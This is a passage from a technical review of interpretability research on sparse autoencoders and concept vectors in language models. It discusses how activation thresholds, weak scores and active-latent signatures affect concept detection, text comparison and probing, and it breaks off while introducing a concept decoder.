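p = ‖x‖ ‖e‖ cos θ + a

Here ‖x‖ and ‖e‖ are the lengths of the activation vector and the latent's encoder row, θ is the angle between them, and a is a constant. If the lengths do not vary much, a small p means a small cosine, so the activation vector hardly points in the latent's direction. Dooms and Wilhelm confirmed on GPT-2 small that stronger activations tended to have larger cosines. They conclude that a latent with a small activation has probably not detected anything, and advise setting a minimum activation when evaluating latents.

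They also found latents whose encoder rows had barely changed during training. Nearly all of these had a maximum activation below 3, and many were hard to interpret. A minimum activation threshold would remove such latents from an analysis entirely, which seems safer than using the threshold to judge whether a concept is present at an individual token.

At a single token, a small cosine means only that the concept accounts for a small part of the activation vector. In the earlier "Canada" example, "starts with C" was present with a cosine of 0.11, while "legal language" was absent with a cosine of 0.26, so ranking by angle puts the absent concept first. Small cosines are also normal when many concepts are present. If a vector is the sum of 50 equally strong concepts at right angles to each other, its cosine with each of them is only 0.14.

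### SuperActivators

Goldberg and colleagues tested weak scores against human labels in a study released in December 2025 and later revised. They used datasets in which people had marked the part of each text or image that contains a concept, so they could see the concept's score at every token (in images, a small patch) where it is present, including tokens where the score is low.

Goldberg and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14 for images, Qwen3-Embedding-4B for text, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct for both. They made vectors for each concept in several ways, including averaging the activation vectors of labelled tokens, fitting linear classifiers, clustering tokens and using SAE latents. The main results are for linear classifiers on Llama.

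They first compared the scores of tokens inside the marked regions with the scores of tokens from samples without the concept, and the two groups overlapped heavily. For OpenSurfaces, a dataset of images labelled with materials and objects, they set a threshold that only 2% of the scores from samples without the concept exceeded. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the scores from marked regions exceeded it, averaged over concepts. This share was generally lower for text.

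Scores above the threshold set for a concept are about 20 times as common on tokens where the concept is present as on tokens where it is absent. Scores below the threshold are common in both groups, occurring on 60% of tokens with the concept and 98% of tokens without it, so a low score is only mild evidence that the concept is absent. However, most images with a concept had at least one token above the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators.

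This suggests a simple detector that takes a concept's highest score at any token of a text or image and classifies the concept as present if that score exceeds the concept's threshold. Goldberg and colleagues chose each threshold on labelled validation data to maximize F1 in distinguishing samples with the concept from samples without it.

They compared this detector with others that used the average score over all tokens, the last token's score, a random token's score, or the score of a special token that summarizes the sample. These baselines had their own tuned thresholds, and every method based on concept vectors could use its best layer. Another baseline was to ask the model whether the concept was present. The table gives the best of these alternatives for each dataset.

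| Dataset | Content | Best alternative | F1 of best alternative | F1 of highest-score detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | images of everyday objects | asking the model | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | images of surfaces and materials | average score | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | images of objects and scenes | average score | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | parts of arguments in student essays | summary token | 0.55 | 0.64 |
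| El Capitan | topics in software reviews | summary token | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | emotions in short texts | summary token | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The gains of 6 to 14 points show that the strongest score is a good indicator, but weaker scores might be too. To find out, Goldberg and colleagues varied the same detector's threshold to change the share of scores from marked regions that passed. For most concepts, F1 was highest when only the top 5% to 10% passed. Lowering the threshold further let in more genuine scores, but also so many false ones that detection got worse.

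The best threshold also varied between concepts, but using the top 10% for all of them worked nearly as well. This fixed rule beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, and on the eighth the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

DebugML, the research group behind the study, condenses the advice to "Ignore the bulk, only trust the tail" in a plain-language summary. The bulk is large, since in most samples fewer than one in five tokens in a marked region were SuperActivators.

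A detector that reports a concept if any one token passes a threshold needs a much higher threshold than one that judges a single token, because every token is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose 2% of tokens without the concept pass the threshold, and a text has 100 tokens. If the tokens were independent, a text without the concept would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. With a rate of 0.01% per token, the chance would be 1%. Scores within a text are not independent, so the real chance would differ.

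A detector that combined the scores differently might make better use of the weak ones. The average over all tokens includes them, and in every dataset it did worse than the highest score. But the average also includes every token outside the marked region, which lowers the score of a concept that appears in only a few words. None of the detectors compared learned from labels how much weight to give a weak score.

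The strong tokens can also help locate the rest of the concept. Attribution methods estimate how much each token contributes to some target. Researchers often use the concept's vector, an average over many samples, as the target. Goldberg and colleagues instead used the average activation vector of the SuperActivators in the sample itself. They tested nine attribution methods on COCO and PERSUADE, and the resulting maps matched the regions that people had marked at least as well as maps made with the concept's vector, and usually better. This works only for samples that contain a SuperActivator. The improvement suggests that some tokens with weak scores resemble the strong tokens in ways that the concept's vector does not capture.

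### Why a few tokens might score so highly

Goldberg and colleagues attribute the gap between strong and weak scores to attention heads. Their theory assumes that a head is aligned with a concept. Such a head uses the concept's scores to decide where each token should look, and then adds what it finds to the same concept's score. In the simplest version, the score s of a token becomes

new s = s + λ × (weighted average of all tokens' scores)

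The attention weight from a token with score s to another token with score t is proportional to e^(γst). The constants λ and γ are positive and measure how strongly the head writes and reads the concept. A token with a high score therefore attends mainly to other tokens with high scores, while a token with a score of zero attends to all tokens equally.

Suppose there are ten tokens. One scores 2, one scores 1, and the other eight score 0. With both constants at 0.5, one layer changes the scores as follows:

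| Token | Old score | Weighted average | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 2 | 0.97 | 2.48 |
| Second | 1 | 0.57 | 1.29 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

For the strongest token, the weights are in the ratio e² to e to 1, so it gives 41% of its attention to itself, 15% to the second token and 44% to the other eight together. The weighted average is 0.41 × 2 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.97, and half of this is added to its score. (The eight tokens at zero contribute nothing to the average.)

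Both gaps were 1 to begin with. The upper gap, between the strongest token and the second, grows to about 1.20, while the lower gap, between the second token and the rest, grows to about 1.14. Goldberg and colleagues prove that every gap grows in this way:

new gap = (1 + λγV) × old gap

V is the variance of the scores under the attention weights, averaged over scores between the two ends of the gap. In the example, V is about 0.79 for the upper gap and 0.55 for the lower one. They also prove that the upper gaps grow faster if the scores are skewed upwards under the attention weights, meaning that a few lie far above the average.

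The process does not continue indefinitely. As the highest score grows, every token with a positive score attends more to the strongest token, so all of them receive nearly the same addition. If we repeat the calculation for the ten tokens, the upper gap again grows faster in the second layer, but the lower gap grows faster in the third. After five layers the scores are about 10.9, 8.9 and 5.8. The second score has risen from 50% to 81% of the highest, and the tokens that began at zero have reached 53%. Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers and too much noise to get far into this second stage.

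The example could also explain some weak scores. After the first layer, eight tokens have a score of 0.15 although the concept was absent from them. Such a score is correct evidence that the concept occurs somewhere in the text, but it is a false positive for someone trying to locate the concept. Goldberg and colleagues avoided this complication by taking their comparison tokens only from samples without the concept.

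The extended theory includes noise from the other parts of the model. With this noise, a gap between two tokens' scores reliably grows only if it is large compared with the whole spread of scores. Tokens with similar scores can change rank from layer to layer, so the order of the weak scores may mean little.

To check the assumptions, the researchers looked for attention heads aligned with each concept and found at least one in every model. Removing these heads narrowed the gaps between the strongest scores and the rest more than removing random heads did. This supports the theory but does not show how much of the gap such heads produce. The theory also assumes an initial upward skew without explaining it. In the equation, every token can attend to every other, whereas in Llama and Qwen3 a text token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

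### Limits of the detection result

Choosing the thresholds requires labelled validation data. Even the fixed 10% rule needs it, because someone has to mark where a concept is present before finding the top 10% of its scores. A concept that a researcher has just discovered in a dictionary has no such labels. Goldberg and colleagues also cannot yet explain why the best percentage differs between concepts.

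The advice to keep only the top 5% to 10% does not apply to SAE latents. With latents as concept vectors, the detector remained competitive, but its F1 was similar whatever share of the scores was kept. Goldberg and colleagues think this is because SAE training already encourages sparsity. If the activation rule has already removed most of the unreliable scores, a second cut-off can do little good and may also do little harm, so the result is weak evidence about the scores that the SAE set to zero.

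A detection experiment also cannot show that the model ignores weak activations, since a high threshold may be best for predicting a label even if the model uses every score. In the ten-token example, the model does use weak activations. Changing the second token's score from 1 to 0 would lower the strongest token's new score from 2.48 to 2.45.

Bricken and colleagues came closer to measuring how the model uses the Arabic latent by setting it to zero while the model read a text. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters in passages where the latent had been very active and, to a lesser degree, in passages where it had been about half as active. In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the scores of possible next tokens is roughly proportional to its activation, so even a weak activation has a small effect. Bricken and colleagues say this is less certain for larger models,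 which have more steps between a latent and the output.

### Choosing a cut-off after training

JumpReLU learns its thresholds during training, to balance reconstruction against sparsity. Someone who wants a yes-or-no answer from a finished dictionary, or from a concept vector, needs another rule. The common rules can give very different answers on the same data. Here is an invented example with 1,000 tokens, 20 of which contain the concept:

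| Score | Tokens without the concept | Tokens with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |

The concept is present at 2% of all tokens and at 8% of those that score 0.5. A score of 0.5 is therefore evidence for the concept, but 12 out of 13 such tokens do not contain it. The rules treat these tokens as follows:

| Rule | Scores that pass | Tokens that pass | Of these, with the concept |
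|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above zero | 0.5 and up | 98 | 18 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.5 and up | 98 | 18 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 and up | 22 | 12 |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 1 and up | 22 | 12 |
| Best F1 | 1 and up | 22 | 12 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 2 and up | 9 | 8 |
| Top 20% of scores where the concept is present | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Above the highest score seen | none | 0 | 0 |

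Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of tokens with the concept that pass the threshold and the share of tokens without it that fail. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) uses it to set thresholds for a system that applies logical rules to concepts found with an SAE. In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 admits 80 false alarms, but these are only 8% of the 980 tokens without the concept, so they hardly lower balanced accuracy. They lower F1 much more because it compares them with the number of correct detections. The two rules differ more when the concept is rarer, and balanced accuracy will usually keep more of the weak activations.

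If there are no labels, Helff and colleagues set the threshold to zero by default, so any activation that passes the SAE's own rule counts.

Other rules that need no labels use only the distribution of a latent's activations. In *LLMSymGuard*, a filter for harmful prompts also called ConceptGuard, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) tried three such rules: a percentile, the mean plus a number of standard deviations, and the highest activation seen in a reference dataset.

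A percentile threshold limits how often a latent can pass, regardless of how often its concept occurs. If the percentile is calculated with zeros included, a latent active at 0.5% of tokens has a 99th percentile of zero, so all its activations pass. For a latent active at 20% of tokens, only the strongest 5% of its activations pass. Excluding the zeros removes this difference, but the threshold then discards the same share of every latent's activations, even if all of them are correct.

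The mean plus γ standard deviations is stricter for frequent latents. Suppose a latent is active with the same strength at a share p of tokens and is zero elsewhere. Its activations pass only if

p < 1 / (1 + γ²)

With γ = 3, a latent active at 10% of tokens or more would never pass. For one active at 0.1% of tokens, the cut-off would be only about a tenth of its usual strength. But a rarer concept needs stronger evidence if we want to be equally sure of every detection. Real activations vary in strength, so frequent latents would sometimes pass, but the cut-off would still tend to be easier for rarer ones to pass.

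The strictest rule sets the threshold at the highest activation seen in the reference data, so nothing in that data can exceed it. A single unusual token can make this threshold very high.

Aswal and Hudelot compared these rules using 134 latents from the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For every version of the filter that blocked any harmful prompts, the best cut-off was 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a cut-off of 3.5 standard deviations, a version that blocked a prompt if any latent passed at any token stopped 93% of harmful prompts but also 91% of harmless ones. The best version used a cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations and required eight latents to pass at the same token. It stopped 79% of harmful prompts and 22% of harmless ones. Aswal and Hudelot seem to have picked these settings on the same prompts they used for the results, so the rates may be somewhat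 optimistic. The comparison suggests that moderately strong activations can be more useful than very strong ones if several latents have to pass at the same token.

Helff and colleagues subtract the threshold from each score and set negative results to zero. Like the L1 penalty, this shrinks the weakest surviving scores by the largest proportion. A score just over the threshold then has very little effect on later steps, which reduces the difference between barely passing and barely failing.

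Applying the threshold after averaging lets weak scores add up. Helff and colleagues offer this option for concepts such as sarcasm, which may belong to a whole passage more than to any one word. Steerling-8B, a language model built around concept scores, also pools weak scores over chunks of text. If a concept raises every token's score by 0.3 and random noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, no single token is convincing evidence of the concept. But if the noise is independent across tokens, the average over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the increase of 0.3 is easy to detect. For a concept that scores 3 at one token and zero at the other 99, however, the average is 0.03, and the highest score is better evidence that the concept is present.

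Averaging can use only the weak scores that earlier steps have kept. Before averaging, Helff and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring latents at each token, so a latent that just misses the cutoff at every token has an average of zero, however long the passage is.

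## Comparing texts by their sets of active concepts

Besides detecting single concepts, researchers compare texts by the whole set of latents active on each. This comparison uses only which latents are active, so a latent just over its threshold counts as much as one far above it, and a latent below its threshold counts as absent. If these sets followed meaning, similar texts would share many latents, and adding a detail to a description would add latents without removing any. Bolik and colleagues tested both expectations.

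### Signatures and Jaccard overlap

The signature of a token is its set of active latents, and the signature of a longer stretch of text combines the sets of all its tokens. The usual measure of similarity between two signatures A and B is the Jaccard overlap:

J = (number of latents in both A and B) / (number of latents in A or B)

It is 1 if the signatures are identical and 0 if they share nothing. Here are invented pre-activations at the word "shovel", with and without an adjective before it:

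| Latent | "shovel" | "yellow shovel" |
|---|---|---|
| tool | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| garden | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| metal | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| yellow | 0 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the signatures are {tool, garden, metal} and {tool, garden, yellow}. They share two latents out of four, so J is 0.5. If "metal" had stayed at 0.82, J would have been 0.75. A change of 0.04 in one score therefore lowers the overlap by a third. The cosine similarity of the two columns, which uses the strengths, is about 0.91 either way.

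Bolik and colleagues also use the lost-latent rate, the share of the first signature that is missing from the second. Here it is one third. For two signatures of equal size, the rate is (1 − J)/(1 + J), so one can compare experiments that report different measures.

### Where the sets behave as expected

Bolik and colleagues began with artificial vectors built from known concepts. The concepts' directions were nearly at right angles, and each concept was present in 20% of the vectors, always at strength 1. They trained ReLU SAEs on these vectors, then compared the signature of two combined concepts with the union of their separate signatures. With 10, 50 or 100 concepts in 50 dimensions, the overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1. In 1,000 dimensions, the overlap was poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than concepts, and it rose sharply once the two numbers were comparable.

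Sets can therefore combine as expected, but the toy model makes this easy because no concept is only weakly present and the vector for two concepts is exactly the sum of their separate vectors. In a language model, by contrast, one word can change how the model represents another.

For natural text, they took 30,000 snippets of up to 100 characters from the Pile, a large text collection. The set of latents active anywhere in a snippet can include much of the dictionary, so they matched individual tokens instead. For each token in one snippet, they found the token in the other that shared the most active latents with it. They then averaged the numbers of shared latents over all tokens and in both directions.

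Snippets with high scores often shared a subject or format. One group was about political conferences, another consisted of mathematics exercises, and a third of encyclopedia entries listing the meanings of a name. In the third group, the active concepts overlapped most at the names, which were all different, rather than at the shared phrase "may refer to". This suggests that signatures capture more than repeated words. But these are examples from one small model, Gemma 3 270M, with no overall measure of how well the method works and no comparison with dense vectors.

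Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured the overlap for 300 sentences in Gemma 3 27B, using the signature at the last token and averaging over all layers. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Because the paraphrase differed in language, script and wording, much of the extra overlap must come from the shared meaning.

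### Human categories and typical members

A harder test is whether signatures group words as people do. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues found that dense vectors from more than 40 language models recovered the categories fairly well but matched the typicality ratings only weakly.

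Bolik and colleagues repeated the experiment with signatures. They placed each word in the sentence "This is a …" and combined the signatures of the word's own tokens. They grouped the words by Jaccard overlap and, for comparison, by the cosine similarity of dense vectors. They scored the groups with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human categories and about 0 for chance. The table gives each method's score at its best layer in the Gemma 3 models. Ranges cover dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents.

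| Model | Dense vectors | Signatures, target L0 of 10–20 | Signatures, target L0 of 60–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.40–0.42 | 0.42–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.43–0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.36–0.38 | 0.41–0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.36–0.39 | 0.44 |

Signatures also did worse than dense vectors in GPT-2 small (0.22 against 0.30), Llama 3.1 8B (0.30 against 0.43) and Mistral 7B (0.29 against 0.31). Bolik and colleagues conclude that signatures do not improve on dense vectors. The overall results support this, although the best signatures did slightly better in the three largest Gemma models.

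The SAEs with the higher L0 did better in all ten Gemma comparisons, so the latents that a sparser SAE leaves out seem to carry some information about categories. But the SAEs were trained separately and their dictionaries also differ, so this result does not isolate the effect of the threshold.

To test typicality, Bolik and colleagues ranked the members of each category by their similarity to the category's name. The correlations between the rankings from signatures and the human rankings were scattered around zero. Rankings from dense vectors correlated about as poorly, so the threshold cannot be the main reason. Signatures mostly followed the model's own similarities, which already differ from human judgements.

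### Adding adjectives to a noun

The second main experiment used 200 nouns, each with five adjectives for properties such as colour, size and condition. Bolik and colleagues added the adjectives one at a time, again after "This is a", and recorded the signature only at the noun's tokens. They expected "yellow shovel" to keep the latents of "shovel" and gain some for "yellow".

Adding adjectives to a noun typically removed between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents. The loss grew by roughly 20 percentage points as the number of adjectives rose from one to five. It was also larger in later layers, where a single adjective removed about half of the latents. These trends held in all the models tested, which were Gemma 3 models from 270M to 27B, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss, and each further one removed fewer of the latents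 active just before it was added.

Some of these losses may be correct. In "This is a shovel", a latent might represent "noun directly after an article", which stops being true when "yellow" is added before the noun. That would help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. The experiment has no human ratings of how much each adjective changes the meaning, so we cannot use it to distinguish such cases from the loss of "tool" or "metal".

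Bolik and colleagues then checked whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's computation. For the phrase with one adjective, they applied the SAE from the layer where a latent was lost to the vectors from earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the latents lost in middle layers had been active earlier, usually at the noun. The share was lower for latents lost in early or late layers. It stayed around 40% in Llama and reached about 80% in Mistral, where only a few layers had SAEs.

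They infer from this that the model still uses many of the lost latents. This is possible, but they did not test it by changing any of the latents and checking whether the output changed. An SAE trained on one layer may also represent another layer's vectors inaccurately.

### Near zero or strongly negative

A lost latent may have become slightly weaker, or the vector may now point away from it. To distinguish these cases, Bolik and colleagues classified a latent's pre-activation as near zero if it lay between −θ and θ, and negative if it was below −θ. For JumpReLU, θ was the latent's own threshold. For other SAEs, they set θ to 0.1, which they describe as a pragmatic choice.

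The results depended on the model. The table below covers the noun's tokens after one adjective and is limited to lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer.

| Model | Activation rule | Pre-activations of the lost latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | JumpReLU | mostly near zero, about 80% in the 270M model |
| Llama 3.1 8B | threshold set after TopK training | far more near zero than negative |
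| GPT-2 small | TopK | few in either group |
| Mistral 7B | ReLU | almost all negative |

These differences may come more from the activation rules than from the models. A ReLU keeps every positive value, so a lost latent in Mistral cannot have even a small positive pre-activation. If typical pre-activations are much larger than 0.1, nearly all the lost latents will count as negative. Under TopK, a latent can drop out of the top k while still scoring well above zero, which puts it in neither group. This probably explains the GPT-2 result.

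The near-zero group in the Gemma result is also broad. If a latent's threshold is 0.8, the group includes both 0.78, which is just below the threshold, and 0, where the vector gives no sign of the latent. The 80% shows that most of these latents were not strongly opposed, but not how many would be active at a slightly lower threshold.

The result also depends on token position. When all the tokens of the phrase were included instead of just the noun, 10% to 20% of these latents in Gemma 3 270M were consistently negative. Most lost latents that had never been active earlier followed neither pattern across the preceding layers.

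### Why a fixed count cannot pass

A TopK SAE keeps the same number of latents with or without the adjective, so each latent the adjective adds replaces another. If k is 32 and "yellow" adds eight latents at the noun, eight of the original 32 are lost, or 25%. In the shovel example with k = 3, "yellow" displaces "metal" even if the score for "metal" stays at 0.82. Bolik and colleagues therefore say that TopK SAEs are structurally unable to preserve the whole signature while adding to it.

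The exception is a token with fewer than k active latents, where the fixed count isn't limiting anything and new latents need not displace old ones. Huang and colleagues point out that when k is large, some of the top k scores are often negative, and the ReLU that follows sets them to zero.

JumpReLU does not fix the number of latents active at each token, and the Gemma SAEs that use it still lost many latents. The fixed number guarantees some loss in GPT-2, but it cannot explain the results in general.

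### How much the threshold explains

If the active latents in Bolik and colleagues' experiment resemble those that Karne examined, small drops below the threshold can explain only part of the loss. At layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, only 11.6% of active latents were within 10% of their threshold. The median activation was 1.67 times the threshold, so a latent at the median had to lose about 40% of its strength to drop out. When half of such a signature disappears, some of the lost latents must have weakened by about that much, even if the weakest half was lost.

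Narrow misses matter more in TopK SAEs with a large k, as the earlier paraphrase tests showed. In those tests, Huang and colleagues also examined 49 cases in which an SAE with k = 128 and 12,288 latents lost a rare latent. The median rank of these latents on the paraphrase was 158, only 30 places below the cutoff. The signature omits them, just as it omits the thousands of latents ranked below them.

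### What the strengths add

Weak latents would have less effect on a measure that used activation strengths. One option is to sum the smaller of the two activations for each latent and divide by the sum of the larger ones. In the shovel example, losing "metal" lowers this weighted overlap from 0.74 to 0.61, while the Jaccard overlap falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The main experiments did not include such a measure. A signature leaves out the strengths, the weak latents and the reconstruction error all at once, so comparing it with dense vectors cannot show which omission lowered the category scores.

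Separate evidence suggests that activation strengths carry information. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and similar networks whose latents could only be 0 or 1. These networks reconstructed the model's activations less accurately than ordinary ones, and substituting their reconstructions into the model harmed its predictions more. Some binary latents were active at more than half of all tokens and were hard to interpret, whereas no latent in the comparable ordinary network was active at more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moved information from the weak activations into these frequent latents.

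Knowing which latents are active can be enough to classify a whole text. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* tests a classifier that keeps all active latents, sums each one's activations over the text, and replaces the total with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise. On tasks such as detecting toxic text, this did better than classifiers that used word counts or the dense vector at the last token. Activation strengths still affect which totals exceed 1, and many weak activations of the same latent can add up to more than 1.

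### The dictionary or the context

The dictionary could cause losses through absorption, where a specific latent replaces a general one. For example, a "garden tools" latent might activate instead of the "tool" latent once the description is detailed enough. The Gemma 3 SAEs used Matryoshka training, which is meant to reduce absorption, but they lost latents in much the same way as the others. Absorption is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though the comparison is between different models and does not isolate the effect of the training method. It also does not rule out the mixing of concepts that a low L0 can cause.

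To test for interference, Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of latent directions to the vector for the bare noun. In Gemma, combinations with only positive weights removed about as many latents as real adjectives did in some early and middle layers, but they did not reproduce the increase in losses with depth. In GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, negative and mixed weights caused high losses too. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference may contribute but cannot explain the whole pattern. The added vector was as long as the original, which may be a much larger change than an adjective makes.

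Much of the loss probably comes from the model's own use of context. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) changed the text around a phrase and compared the signatures at the phrase's last token, using 1,000 texts and 27 SAEs for eight models. The table shows their results beside Karne's.

| Change | Jaccard overlap | Active latents lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
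| Serbian text moved from Latin to Cyrillic script | 0.73 | – | Karne |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 | 19% | Mei and Ma |
| English paraphrase | 0.63 | – | Karne |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | – | Karne |
| Irrelevant sentence placed before the text | 0.38 | 47% | Mei and Ma |

Adding an irrelevant sentence removed nearly half of the active latents, about as many as one adjective did in later layers. Large losses can therefore have causes unrelated to how adjectives and nouns combine. When Mei and Ma stopped the small language model Pythia-70M from attending to the added sentence, the changes in the most consistently responsive latents shrank to about 5.5% of their original size. The SAE was the same in both cases, so most of those changes came from information that the model had moved between tokens. However, Pythia reacted unusually strongly to added sentences, and the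 share of changes that comes from such information may be lower in other models.

Other tests gave similar results. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that many latents are inactive on shortened versions of the texts that had activated them. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between active concepts by roughly 30%.

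The model's vector can change even when the concept is still in the text. Karne selected latents with labels such as "political leaders" that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. At layer 53, these latents were inactive on 7% of other English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian versions in Latin script, and 35% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic, which changes the script but not the meaning.

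Bolik and colleagues do not report how far the dense vectors moved when they added each adjective. That measurement would help separate the effect of context from the effect of the SAE. Without such a baseline, a Jaccard overlap is hard to interpret. A value near 0.4 may mean that two sentences in different languages have the same meaning, or that the same phrase appears after an irrelevant sentence.

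## What can still be read from the concepts that are kept

The signatures of two texts can differ a lot even when both codes carry the same information. A more direct way to measure what a sparse code has lost is to give it to a classifier or a second language model and see which questions that model can still answer. A similar model given the full activation vector provides the baseline.

### Classifiers trained on latents

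In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text, took the activation vector at the last token in layer 20, and trained probes (classifiers) to predict the answer. For the full vector, they tried five kinds of probe, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

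For the SAE probes, Kantamneni and colleagues passed the same vectors through Gemma Scope SAEs and picked the k latents (16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. They then fitted a logistic regression to those latents alone. Such a probe can miss a concept if the SAE has no latent for it, if the latent's activation fell below its threshold, or if the latent was not among the k selected.

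Sparse codes could still let a probe learn from fewer examples, because if one latent stands for the concept, the probe has to learn one weight instead of thousands. To test this, the researchers picked the probe that did best on validation data for each task, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates improved AUC on new data. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" text above a random "no" text (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

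With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average AUC. An extra option can lower the average because the probe that does best on validation data may do worse on new data.

SAE probes did not help in harder conditions either:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalanced data:** between 5% and 95% of the examples labelled "yes".
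- **Noisy data:** up to half of the training labels flipped.

In the first two conditions, SAE probes were selected on up to 40 tasks, including some ties that the researchers decided in favour of the SAE, but the average AUC did not improve at any setting. Noisy labels make validation data unreliable, so in that condition the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the full vector, and the SAE probe did worse on average. The overall results were the same for Llama 3.1 8B in all these conditions.

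Probes worked better on Gemma Scope SAEs with a higher L0, and when they used more latents. Dictionary size made little difference between about 16,000 and a million latents. The weaker activations that a higher L0 admits may therefore contain useful evidence, although SAEs trained at different L0 values also learn different directions.

Activation strengths helped too. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* had reported good results from replacing each latent's total activation with 0 or 1, but when Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar with each latent's highest activation in the text, their probes got worse.

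### Why other studies found an advantage

Some earlier studies found that SAE probes outperformed probes on the full vector, and the choice of baseline seems to explain part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on a random sample of 60 tasks. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baseline on 2.2% of tasks. When the SAE probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the baseline still used only the last token, they won on 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, a drop of only about half a dozen tasks.

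In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution against attributing the whole disagreement to baselines. The studies also used different models, data and ways of selecting latents.

The sparse code did better in one of Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, which used a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, a classifier using a single latent agreed with the vote more often than one using 128 latents, which agreed more often than logistic regression on the full vector. All three classifiers had learned from the original labels, and a classifier with less information may be less able to fit the mistakes in them. On the whole dataset, however, the three were about equally accurate.

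### A replication with the whole code

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, repeated the comparison on eight text-classification datasets. Their probes could use every latent in the code, which removes the loss from selecting k of them. They also tested codes produced by a search instead of a trained encoder. For each activation vector, the search looks for a few directions that rebuild it well, using a dictionary trained for this purpose.

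| What the probe reads | Accuracy, Pythia-70M | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation vector | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE code | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Code from a separate search | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, performance fell by about one percentage point with the SAE code and did not fall with the code from the search. The search uses an L1 penalty instead of a fixed number of latents, so its codes may contain more active latents than the SAE's.

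To find the source of the SAE's losses, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial vectors with known concepts. They trained probes on some combinations of concepts and tested them on combinations not seen in training. The search reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations when it used the true concept directions, but did little better than the SAE's own encoder when it used the SAE's dictionary. The losses therefore came mainly from the directions in the dictionary, and keeping more of the weak activations would not have fixed that.

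They also point out that the full vector can contain more information than a linear probe can read from it. By bounds like those described earlier, with a million possible concepts and 100 present at once, a linear reader needs about 20,000 dimensions and a nonlinear one about 920. A good sparse code could therefore make some information easier to read than it was in the original vector.

These comparisons all involve a trained SAE or a new dictionary, so they do not isolate the effect of the cut-off. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2026 paper on image classification, comes closer by taking an existing classifier that scores every concept in a list and keeping only the highest scores. Accuracy fell consistently, which suggests that the lower scores had helped to identify the image.

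### A decoder that receives 16 concepts per token

A probe answers one fixed question. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, instead trained a language model to answer questions in ordinary English about another model's internal state, using only a sparse code. The model under study was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each token, an encoder computes

a′ = W TopK(Ea + b)

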